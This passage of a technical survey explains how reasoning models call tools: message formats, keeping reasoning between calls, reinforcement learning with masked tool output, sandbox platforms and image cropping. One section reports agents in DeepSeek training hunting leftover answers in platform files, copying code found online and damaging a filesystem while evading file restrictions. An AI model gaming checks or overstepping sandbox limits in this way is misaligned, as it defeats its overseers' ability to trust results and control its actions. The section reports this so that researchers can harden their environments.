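The harness also has to handle calls it can't run. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b calls a tool named apply_patch every time it edits a file, whether or not the harness defines one. Even with no tool definitions in the prompt, the model tries to call tools from its training. The harness can return an error message as the result so that the model can try something else, or the developer can add a tool with the expected name.

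### The gpt-oss message format

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony, which keeps reasoning, tool calls and answers apart. Every message starts with a header that gives its role. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, the model's own messages and finally tool output. If the model follows this order, instructions in a web page returned by a tool should not override the user's request.

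For the model's own messages, the header also names one of three channels:

| Channel | What the model writes there | For the user to see? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | Its reasoning trace, and most calls to the built-in browser and Python tools | No |
| Commentary | Calls to functions that the developer has defined, and sometimes a short plan before several calls | Only the plan |
| Final | The answer | Yes |

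OpenAI's guide to the format illustrates the loop with a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes and closes an analysis message stating that it needs the weather function. It then opens a commentary message with a header addressed to that function, writes the city as structured data and ends with a "call" marker. The harness runs the function and adds a message with the function's name as its role and the model as its recipient. The harness then opens a new message for the model, which continues from there.

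A finished answer ends with a different marker, "return". Both markers signal the serving software to stop generating, but only "call" signals a tool call to run. Before storing a finished answer in the conversation history, a harness has to replace "return" with the ordinary end-of-message marker, because the model's input format uses that marker for earlier messages.

The built-in tools keep some of the material the model works with outside its context. The Python tool runs in a notebook that keeps variables between calls, so later code can use an earlier number without the model writing it out again. Each run can take up to 120 seconds. The browser tool has separate functions to search, to open a page at a given line and to find an exact phrase on it, so the model may need several calls to read one long page.

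### Three designs with the same name

"Tool use inside the chain of thought" can refer to at least three designs. One puts the calls in the same channel as the reasoning, as gpt-oss does with its browser and Python tools. The Python tool's description tells the model to use it "in your chain of thought". OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those for o3, its earlier closed model that calls tools within its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Calls to functions that a developer adds go in the commentary channel, although OpenAI also describes these calls as part of the chain of thought.

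DeepSeek-V4 instead alternates think blocks with tool calls. Its template requires the model to close its think block before each call, and the model can open another once the result arrives. The Iceland example would have three blocks. Developers call this interleaved thinking, a name they also use for gpt-oss's approach.

V4 also has its own format for tool calls, in which text inputs are written exactly as they are and only other types, such as numbers and lists, use JSON. Many models write tool inputs in JSON, a common format for structured data that requires a backslash before a quotation mark inside text. Sending a page of code this way takes many backslashes, and one mistake can make the whole call unreadable. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4's format reduced errors in tool calls.

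In the remaining design, the model reasons once at the start and then makes its tool calls without further reasoning. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese developer of the open-weight model M2, calls this front-loading and advises against it. For the Iceland question, the model could plan a search and a division, but it would not know that the search would return two population figures. It would then have to choose between them without writing out its reasoning, or reason in its visible text.

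gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 handle tool calls in similar ways. Both models stop at a call and continue after the result. In OpenAI's weather example, gpt-oss, like DeepSeek-V4, closes its reasoning before starting the call. The labels still matter because software uses them to decide which text to show users and which to delete later.

The practice of alternating between reasoning and tool calls comes from ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. They prompted language models with worked examples that cycled through thoughts, actions and observations. Newer models learn this pattern in training, so prompts no longer need to include examples of it.

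He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, tested how much the reasoning before each call contributes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions that use Python, in one version with reasoning at every step and in the other with none. These are the scores:

| Test | No reasoning | Reasoning at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 |
| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 |
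| GPQA-Diamond | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The gains are large on competition maths and small on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. But a model that reasoned only at the start would probably also beat one that never reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from alternating.

Reasoning at every step also uses more tokens and makes responses slower, as vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking* warns. To limit this, Zhipu AI lets developers switch thinking on or off for each request within a session, from GLM-4.7 onwards. For example, a developer can leave it off while the model fetches a file and turn it on when the model has to decide what to change. GLM-5.3 is an exception because its thinking is always on.

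### What stays in the context

Reasoning retention is the choice of which earlier reasoning traces to keep in the model's context after each tool result. DeepSeek-R1 discarded old reasoning as soon as a second round of messages arrived. When DeepSeek tried the same rule with tools, the model had to reason through the entire problem again after every call.

As a rough model, suppose understanding the problem takes P tokens of reasoning, each step needs d new tokens, and there are n steps:

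tokens of reasoning with retention: P + n · d

tokens of reasoning without retention: n · (P + d)

If P is 2,000, d is 200 and n is 20, retention needs 6,000 tokens and the alternative needs 44,000. This difference is close to a worst case, because a model can often work out what it was trying to do from its earlier calls and their results.

DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning as long as only tool results arrive. When the user sends a new message, it drops the reasoning but keeps the earlier tool calls and results. DeepSeek found that this still wasted tokens, because the model had to rebuild its understanding from scratch whenever a user sent a follow-up in the middle of a long task. In conversations with tools, V4 keeps all its reasoning until the end. In ordinary chat, it still drops old reasoning at each new message, since DeepSeek sees little benefit in keeping it. *DeepSeek-V4*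 links the change to the model's million-token context, which leaves much more room for old reasoning.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives a rule similar to V3.2's. Analysis messages stay until the model gives its final answer and are then all removed. Tool calls in the commentary channel can remain. But calls to the built-in browser are usually in the analysis channel, so following the rule literally would delete them too.

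Suppose the user in the Iceland example now asks the same question about Norway. Before the new message, the context would contain:

| Rule | What remains | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4, with tools | Everything | 2,550 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Everything except the three pieces of reasoning | 2,220 |
| gpt-oss, built-in tools | The original prompt and the answer | 640 |

The last row assumes that the tools' results also carry the analysis label. If they do, the page is no longer in the model's context when a user asks where the population figure came from, so the model would have to search again or guess.

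The shortest context does not always take the least computation to process, because deleting a trace invalidates the server's saved results for everything after it. Under V3.2's rule, the first deleted trace starts right after token 600, so the server has to process the remaining 1,620 tokens again. Under V4's rule, the earlier context is unchanged, so the server can reuse all its saved results. *Thinking Mode*, Zhipu AI's guide for developers, also lists this as an advantage of keeping traces.

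All the models in the next table are meant to keep their reasoning while they work through a series of tool calls. They differ in what happens when the user sends another message:

| Model | Reasoning from before the new message |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss | Dropped once the model has given a final answer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dropped |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Kept with tools, dropped in ordinary chat |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.3 | Kept by default on Zhipu's Coding Plan service, dropped by default on its standard one |
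| GLM-5.4 | Kept by default |
| Kimi K2.6 | Dropped by default, with an option to keep it |
| Kimi K2.7-code, K3 and K3.1 Pro | Always kept |

Zhipu AI's models have reasoned between tool calls since GLM-4.5, and GLM-4.7 added the option to keep that reasoning across user messages, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-4.7*. Zhipu AI recommends the option mainly for programming and other long tasks with tools. Moonshot offered a similar option in Kimi K2.6, which FriendliAI describes as off by default, then made it always on in its programming model Kimi K2.7-code and the general models that followed. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot have all moved towards keeping more of the reasoning.

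### How much retention helps

In November 2025, MiniMax published scores for M2 with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds:

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
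| xBench (search) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The difference on SWE-bench Verified may be small because much of the progress on a programming task is saved in the files. Without its earlier reasoning, a model can still read the code it changed and its test results. In a long search, the reasoning may be the only record of which leads the model has ruled out and why.

The τ²-bench figure needs some caution because *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists M2 at 76.9 on the same test, ten points below MiniMax's score. DeepSeek averaged the test's three categories, and scores can differ widely between them. V3.2 scored 63.8 on airline tasks and 96.2 on telecom tasks. If MiniMax's 87 is for a single category, the two scores may be compatible, but the 23-point gain would then apply only to that category.

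MiniMax also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to persuade developers to handle M2's reasoning correctly, and in the same post it recommended its paid service for doing so.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that MiniMax designed M2 to be used with its earlier reasoning in the context, so removing that reasoning gives the model input it is less prepared for. The comparison is good evidence that developers who drop M2's reasoning lose accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a model trained from the start to work without its earlier reasoning would do worse.

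He and colleagues ran a separate test with their own maths models and found that keeping the reasoning improved scores on all seven benchmarks. The AIME 2025 score rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or ten more correct answers out of 240 (30 questions with eight attempts at each). The relative gains were 11.6% on AMC 2023 (another school mathematics competition), 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 3.2% on MATH500. None of the gains is large, but luck alone is unlikely to explain an improvement on every benchmark.

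### How programs lost the reasoning

MiniMax made its comparison because many developers were unintentionally discarding M2's reasoning. It traced the problem to the Chat Completions API, OpenAI's format for requests to a model, which many other companies have copied. Under this format, the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every request, so the model receives only what the program sends back.

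In OpenAI's specification, a message from the model has fields for visible text and tool calls but none for raw reasoning, because the company's own hosted models do not expose it. In the Iceland example, a program that followed the specification would send back the search call and its results but omit the 120 tokens of reasoning before them. The request would still succeed, so the developer would see no error, but the model would seem worse at long tasks.

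Companies that serve open-weight models have added a field for the reasoning, but they give it different names. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* recommends "reasoning" and notes that others use "reasoning_content". Zhipu AI and Moonshot chose that name, while MiniMax uses "reasoning_details". A program written for one service can therefore lose the reasoning when a developer switches it to another.

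Anthropic's API accepts earlier reasoning, but MiniMax found that many applications built on it didn't send that reasoning back. OpenAI's newer Responses API can return the raw reasoning and a summary in the same item, so a program can show users the summary and send the raw reasoning back to the model.

OpenAI tells developers not to show gpt-oss's raw reasoning traces to users, because the traces may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. The developer's program still needs to receive the traces, so an operator who deletes them from every response would break the tool loop.

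The model may not read reasoning that a program sends back, because the service applies its own retention rule. Kimi's *Use Thinking Models* tells developers to keep all the reasoning from one series of tool calls, and *Model differences* adds that the necessary parts are selected after the program has sent everything. For K3 and K3.1 Pro, Kimi instructs developers to return the model's complete message unchanged.

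The reasoning text also has to stay unchanged. SiliconFlow's *Interleaved Thinking*, a guide from a company that hosts DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, tells developers not to clean up, merge, split or reorder it. When a service sends a response in fragments, the program has to collect the reasoning, the visible text and the calls separately and reassemble each in order. Even removing a blank line can change the tokens and stop the server from reusing its saved results.

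According to Xiaomi MiMo's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, the Chinese electronics company's service for its MiMo models rejects a request in thinking mode if the history contains tool calls without their reasoning. Developers have to fix their programs before these requests will work, but the error keeps them from unknowingly running a model weakened by the missing reasoning.

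### When tool results look like user messages

Some harnesses don't use the model's own format for tool calls. The model writes a command as ordinary text, and the harness returns the output as a user message. DeepSeek's examples are the programming tool Roo Code and Terminus, the default harness for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench.

DeepSeek-V3.2 can't retain its reasoning between tool calls when a harness sends tool results as user messages. The template deletes the earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, so the model has to start its reasoning over after every call. DeepSeek advises developers to use the non-thinking mode with such harnesses, which produces no reasoning traces to delete.

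On Terminal-Bench 2.0, V3.2 scored 46.4 in thinking mode with the Claude Code harness and 39.3 in non-thinking mode with Terminus. Both the mode and the harness changed, so the seven-point difference can't be attributed to either one alone. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek tried several harnesses, including Roo Code, as well as non-thinking mode, and all the scores were between 72 and 74. This is consistent with MiniMax's small difference on the same test, and suggests that following the advice lowers scores only slightly when the task is to fix bugs.

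DeepSeek repeated the advice for V4, although V4 can keep its reasoning when a user sends a new message. It does so only in conversations that use its tool format. If a harness avoids that format, a long programming task may be handled as ordinary chat, and its reasoning may be lost as before.

Moonshot tested Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using the Terminus-2 harness, with thinking on. It turned on the option to keep reasoning across user messages, so the model kept its reasoning however the harness labelled the tool results. A developer who controls the harness can also keep the reasoning by sending each result in a message with the tool role, as DeepSeek did in some of its tool-use tests.

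## How models are trained to use tools while they reason

To teach models to use tools, developers apply much the same reinforcement learning that taught DeepSeek-R1 to reason. But when a model uses tools, each attempt at a task, called a trajectory, also includes text the model did not write, such as search results and program output.

### Why the update skips tool output

The probability of a trajectory y, given a prompt x, is a product of two parts:

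P(y | x) = (probability of the model's tokens under p_θ) × (probability of the tools' outputs)

Only the first part depends on the weights θ. Training can make the model write a better query, but it can't change what the search engine returns for that query. If a developer applied the update to every token, it would also train the model to write the search results in successful trajectories itself and to avoid writing those in failed ones.

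Developers therefore add a mask that removes tool output from the calculation. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, give this version of the group-relative objective, which training maximises:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ I_{i,t} · min(ρ_{i,t} · Aᵢ, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) ] − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The symbols mean the following:

- G is the number of trajectories in the group, i is the number of one trajectory, and t is a position in it.
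- I_{i,t} is the mask. It is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool did.
- nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in trajectory i.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of trajectory i within its group.
- ρ_{i,t} is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the trajectory.
- ε limits how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability. Jin and colleagues set it to 0.2.
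- D_KL is the divergence of the model π_θ from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for it. The mask applies here too.

The mask does not hide anything from the model, which still reads the search results when it generates the next token.

As an example, suppose a model attempts the earlier question about Iceland's population density four times, and the checker accepts only 3.8. The trajectories are invented:

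| Trajectory | Answer | Model's tokens | Tools' tokens | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches, takes the newer population figure, divides in Python | 3.8 | 440 | 1,510 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Searches, takes the older figure, divides in Python | 3.5 | 420 | 1,510 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Searches, takes the newer figure, divides without Python and slips | 37.9 | 300 | 1,500 | 0 | −0.58 |
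| Answers from memory | 3.3 | 150 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct trajectory has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73. Tool output makes up 77% of that trajectory's tokens. Without the mask, most of the update would train the model to imitate a web page, and each of the model's own tokens would get less than a quarter of the weight it gets with the mask.

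Every token the model wrote in a trajectory gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. The update therefore makes the good search in the second trajectory less probable, along with the bad choice of figure. This group still reinforces searching overall, because the three trajectories that search have a total advantage of +0.58, while answering from memory has −0.58.

Developers vary the details. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 here. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of averaging within each trajectory first, so longer trajectories have more influence.

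Jin and colleagues tested the mask using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. With the mask, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 34.3% without it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it. The mask has remained common. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) both use it. The second paper trains models to decide when to refuse a request as well as when to call a tool.

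### The open experiments of 2025

Search-R1 showed that a model could learn to search from a reward for the final answer alone. At about the same time, Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, and Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, did something similar with Python. All three gave the model credit only for its answer, and all three masked the tool's output. The table shows one model from each:

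| | Search-R1 | ToRL | ReTool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Worked examples first | No | No | Yes |
| Algorithm | PPO | Group-relative | PPO |
| Reward, right / wrong | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| Test | Seven sets of factual questions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 |
| Score | 43.1% | 43.3% | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the tool | 27.6% | About 29% | 40.0% |

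Search-R1 trained for 500 steps on a single machine with eight GPUs. Its search engine returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model could take up to four actions per question. One test question asks where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the perfume, found that it was Britney Spears's, looked her up and answered McComb, Mississippi.

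A fairer baseline is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software runs one search and puts the results in the prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this baseline scored 30.4%. Search-R1 does better because of both its training and its repeated searches, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

ToRL started from base models, with no earlier fine-tuning on worked examples. It used 28,740 competition maths questions with 16 attempts at each, and usually allowed one program run per attempt. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. ToRL scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 questions out of 30, five more than an existing Qwen maths model that could also run code. Li and colleagues report an average of 62.1% for ToRL over five maths tests, but the five scores they list average 56.1%. Its lead over the Qwen model is therefore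 about 9 points instead of the 14.7 they claim.

For ReTool, Feng and colleagues first replaced the hand calculations in written solutions to maths problems with code and its output. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 67.0%. The text-only version took 1,080 steps to reach 40.0%. Steps with tools can take longer, however. In ToRL, allowing one program run doubled the average time per step, from 118 to 237 seconds. Even if tool use also doubled the time per step in ReTool, its 400 steps would have taken less time than the 1,080 text-only steps.

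By the end of reinforcement learning, about 98% of responses from ReTool's model contained code, and the programs were nearly five times longer than before and came earlier in the response. The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because the model no longer did long calculations in writing. The model also learned to repair its programs. After an error message about an undefined function, it wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and ran a corrected version. Feng and colleagues call this emergent because no training example taught it explicitly. The written solutions they started from may have included corrections of other mistakes, so the model may have extended an existing habit to code.

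### Making tasks in bulk

A model that will use many tools needs many tasks, and each task needs a tool environment and a reliable checker. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 of them:

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Synthesised |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Calculation with Python | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
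| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthesised | Synthesised |

To create training questions for web search, DeepSeek had one agent (a model working in a loop with tools) explore an obscure person, place or thing and write a question about it. Several other agents then tried to answer. DeepSeek kept the question only if another agent could confirm that the reference answer was right and all the attempts were wrong, which removed both easy and faulty questions.

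The software tasks come from GitHub, where programmers report problems and submit fixes. An agent built a working copy of each project and ran the project's tests before and after applying the submitted fix. DeepSeek kept a project only if the fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

The 4,417 general tasks run in 1,827 environments that an agent built. For each one, the agent filled a database with information from the web and wrote functions to query it. It then wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution, and gradually made the task harder. The solution could reach the data only through the functions, so a model had to use them to solve the task.

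DeepSeek's example task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must total less than 350 yuan, and other conditions apply to cheaper hotels. The model has to search through many combinations, while the checker only has to test one itinerary against a list of rules.

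DeepSeek discarded every task that the model failed 100 times in a row, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. A task that passes this filter can still be inefficient to train on. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success.

Synthetic tasks can be hard even for stronger models. On a sample of 50 tasks, the experimental model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%. DeepSeek says its reinforcement learning budget had grown to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, the initial stage in which the model learns to predict text.

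Other developers have used synthetic tasks to train search agents. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight model with 30.5 billion parameters, trained on automatically generated data and in custom environments. *QUEST* (2026) describes an open family of research agents trained entirely on synthetic tasks, and reports that the largest model performs best overall among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks.

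### Running the sandboxes

Each attempt at a programming task needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model can change files and run commands without affecting anything else. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that DeepSeek has used for all its sandboxed training and evaluation from V3.2 to V4.1. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 at once. Many are copies of the same environment, since every attempt at a task needs a fresh copy.

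A sandbox is idle most of the time, while the model generates its next command. DeepSeek can therefore put up to 3,200 lightweight sandboxes on one machine, or 800 of a more strongly isolated type. The system has to handle sudden peaks in demand, because a single training job may request 32,000 sandboxes.

Long tasks also have to continue after interruptions, because DeepSeek regularly stops training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. In earlier versions, this ended the program that connected the model to its sandbox, though the sandbox remained. DeepSeek recovered by replaying a log of commands with their recorded results, so no command ran twice. From V4.1 onwards, that program runs on the sandbox platform, and a new training job can reconnect to it and continue the task.

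Agents also build many of the environments on this platform. An agent sets up a project interactively and saves a snapshot of the disk, which becomes the starting point for training. The snapshot could contain the answer to the task, so the builders use separate accounts and DeepSeek removes leftover files before saving.

### How training can turn against tools

Reinforcement learning with tools is often unstable. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes accuracy rising early in training, then falling below that of a model trained without tools. The paper attributes part of the problem to the advantage estimates.

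The advantages in a group add up to zero. Suppose three of four trajectories are correct, which gives them +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. If every trajectory contains the same number of tool-call tokens, the credit for tool calls also adds up to zero. Now suppose each trajectory has a single turn, with 30 tool-call tokens in each correct one and 60 in the wrong one. Ignoring the division by length, the total is:

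3 · 30 · 0.58 − 60 · 1.73 ≈ −52

The update makes tool calls less probable, even though most of the trajectories that used them were correct. Such an imbalance is plausible because harder questions may need longer programs and are more likely to be answered wrongly. If the imbalance persists, the model could stop calling tools almost entirely. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a different way of assigning credit, called TACA, and reports that it keeps both reasoning accuracy and tool-call reliability from declining.

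In Search-R1, rewards also collapsed after many steps of training with the group-relative method, while training with PPO stayed stable. Jin and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform comparably in the end, but the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 35.0% on the tests with the group-relative method and 43.1% with PPO. For the other three models, the group-relative method was about one point better.

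That 7-billion-parameter model did better with smaller groups, averaging 41.0% with one trajectory per question and 35.0% with five. A group of one has no average to compare its reward with, so a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and has no effect on the weights. This may have helped by removing negative updates to reasonable searches, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

A more general difficulty is that one score covers a whole episode, which may contain hundreds of decisions. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) instead scores individual tokens, using a form of on-policy distillation that doesn't need a larger teacher model. The same model computes the token probabilities for each action twice, once with a card of advice drawn from earlier tool failures and once without it. If the card raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, training makes that token more probable without the card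 too.

### Too many calls, and calls for show

A reward for the final answer does not penalize extra tool calls. In the Britney Spears example, the model had the answer after two searches but ran a third to look up McComb. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that its model often checks its work repeatedly, and that on some tests this filled the context and lowered the score. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) calls the general problem tool abuse. Among the methods it compares is ARPO, which is designed to improve multi-step tool use with fewer calls.

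The simplest remedy is to cap the number of tool calls. ToRL ignored any code after the first program, and the model had to finish in text. Raising the cap to two programs improved average accuracy by about two points but made each training step 22% longer. A developer could also subtract a small amount from the reward for each call. With a penalty of 0.05, the model would gain by skipping any call that raised its chance of success by less than five percentage points. The penalty would therefore have to be small for tasks where accuracy matters most.

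Some tool calls don't contribute to the answer. Li and colleagues counted two kinds in ToRL: programs that the interpreter never ran because the model had reached its limit on tool calls, and programs that the model wrote after giving its final answer. Both became rarer during training, even though no penalty specifically targeted them.

Rewarding tool use directly could make useless calls more common. In ToRL, Li and colleagues tried a milder step, deducting 0.5 from the reward when a program failed to run, but this did not improve accuracy. They suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple programs, which rarely fail but also do less. Feng and colleagues did not make ReTool's reward depend on whether programs ran, to reduce the risk that the model would learn to exploit such a reward.

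Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *ToolRL*, arguing that checking only the answer gives too little feedback. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), their reward compares each call with a reference call and gives credit for the right tool, parameter names and values. The disagreement may come from the tasks. A maths model with one Python tool has few choices to make about tools, whereas an assistant with dozens of tools can fail in many ways before it reaches an answer. But comparing calls with a reference also penalises a model that reaches the same result by a different route.

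### When tool text disrupts training

Tool output can be unlike anything the model would write, and everything the model generates afterwards depends on it. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes much of the instability in training to this change in the input. Its method, TAO-RL, removes trajectories in which tool calls failed, then encourages the model to try alternatives at uncertain points just after a tool result, where the next decision matters most.

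SimpleTIR, an earlier method that *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) summarises, removes any trajectory containing a turn with neither code nor a final answer. Filters like these make training cleaner, but one that removed every failed call would also remove the model's practice at fixing its code. ReTool and ToRL deliberately returned error messages to the model to give it that practice.

The quality of the search results also matters. When Jin and colleagues gave Search-R1 five passages per search instead of three, the reward rose faster at first but then declined, and the average test score fell from 43.1% to 40.0%. They suggest that the model learned to rely less on its searches because some passages were irrelevant. With only one passage per search, the score was 37.5%, probably because that passage often lacked the answer.

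DeepSeek's remedies address a related mismatch, between the model that generated a trajectory and the model that learns from it. Its training system generates a large batch of trajectories and then makes several updates, so the weights have changed by the later ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops a trajectory from the update if both of these conditions hold:

Aᵢ < 0

average over its tokens of log(π_old / π_θ) > δ

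Here π_old is the token's probability when the model generated it, π_θ is its current probability, and δ is a threshold that DeepSeek chooses. The rule removes failed trajectories that the current model has become unlikely to write, and keeps all successful ones. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

### Rewards for answers found elsewhere

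A model with a search tool or a command line can sometimes find the answer without doing the task. The checker still gives that answer a reward of 1, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did to get it.

Huang and colleagues report that during DeepSeek's training and evaluation, agents searched the platform's own files and communication channels for leftover answers, and some looked online for existing code that did what the task asked them to write. One attempt to get around file restrictions damaged a filesystem and forced it to shut down. The researchers do not say how often such cases occurred, so it is unclear how much they affected V4's training or scores.

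Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output can't reliably establish whether an agent solved the task as intended. DeepSeek now blocks access to the platform's internal files and channels, even for agents with full administrator rights inside the sandbox. It also gives each task a list of permitted network services, whose contents can change between stages. Huang and colleagues say these controls solve only part of the problem, and they continue to strengthen the platform as models develop.

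### What carries over to new tools

Search-R1's training carried over well to new questions. The model trained on questions from two of the seven datasets, and its lead over retrieval-augmented generation was about 13 points on those two and 12.5 on the other five. However, the model used the same search engine throughout, so this result provides little evidence about how well the training would carry over to unfamiliar tools.

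To test the effect of the synthesised general tasks more closely, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on those tasks, in non-thinking mode. The model improved substantially on the customer-service test τ²-bench, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which use tools connected through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, showed no such improvement.

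This suggests that practice with a wide range of invented tools helps a model use real ones, but that practice with only two kinds of tool does not. The comparison is stronger evidence for variety than for synthetic data, because DeepSeek did not test an equally varied set of real tools. It also does not show how much of the gain would remain in thinking mode.

The finished V3.2 had not trained with the tools in the MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark benchmarks either. It scored 45.9 on MCP-Universe and 38.0 on MCP-Mark, compared with 35.6 and 20.4 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 50.7 and 50.9 for the best closed models. DeepSeek ran both benchmarks in its own environment, which may have favoured its model.

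Models can also carry over habits tied to a particular tool where they don't apply. For example, gpt-oss-120b has called apply_patch in harnesses that don't have it.

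## Reasoning with images by cropping, zooming and drawing

A vision-language model normally converts an image into tokens once, before it starts to reason. To limit the number of tokens, software often shrinks a large photograph first, and small details disappear. With a crop tool, the model can return to the original file while reasoning and view one region more closely.

### A small sign in a large photograph

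Suppose a model uses one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels and accepts at most 1,200 tokens per image. A user uploads a street photograph and asks what a small sign says. To fit the limit, the software shrinks the photograph to a fifth of its width and height. The model then requests a crop of 560 by 420 pixels around the sign, which the tool takes from the original file and enlarges to twice its width and height:

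| | Original file | Whole photograph, as encoded | Crop, as encoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image, in pixels | 5,600 × 4,200 | 1,120 × 840 | 1,120 × 840 |
| Sign, in pixels | 140 × 70 | 28 × 14 | 280 × 140 |
| Height of the letters, in pixels | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Tokens that cover the sign | – | 0.5 | 50 |

The crop gives the sign 100 times as many tokens and adds 1,200 tokens to the context. Enlarging the shrunken copy would not help much, because letters four pixels high are still hard to read when enlarged.

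Longer reasoning in text can't replace the crop. Let S be the words on the sign, V the image tokens and R a trace that the model writes from V. Since R depends on S only through V, information theory gives an upper limit:

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; V)

Here I(S; R) measures how much R reveals about S. A longer trace can make better use of V, for example by guessing the sign's words from the shop behind it, but it can't restore detail that the encoding lost. A crop adds new image tokens, so the limit no longer applies.

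A model can also miss details in a video if it reads too few frames. In one S1Arena-MM task, a model must determine whether a long video contains an inserted clip, and where. Lin and colleagues found that OneJev-27B, which reads one frame per second, answered 94.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 42.2% for Jev-Omni, which reads 16 frames in total. The models differ in other ways too, but Jev-Omni can't detect a clip that falls between the frames it reads.

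### OpenAI's starting point

OpenAI drew attention to this kind of reasoning in April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini and described them as "thinking with images". *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists rotation, contrast enhancement and coding among the operations o3 can use.

OpenAI did not disclose how this worked internally. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists o3 at 95.7% on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o at 66.0%. The two models differ in much more than their image tools, so the gap doesn't measure how much the tools contribute.

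### Learning to zoom

DeepEyes has a single image operation. The model writes the coordinates of one or more boxes, and the tool returns those regions as new images. It can do this up to six times per question. Zheng and colleagues trained it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B using group-relative reinforcement learning, without worked examples. The reward for a trajectory τ is:

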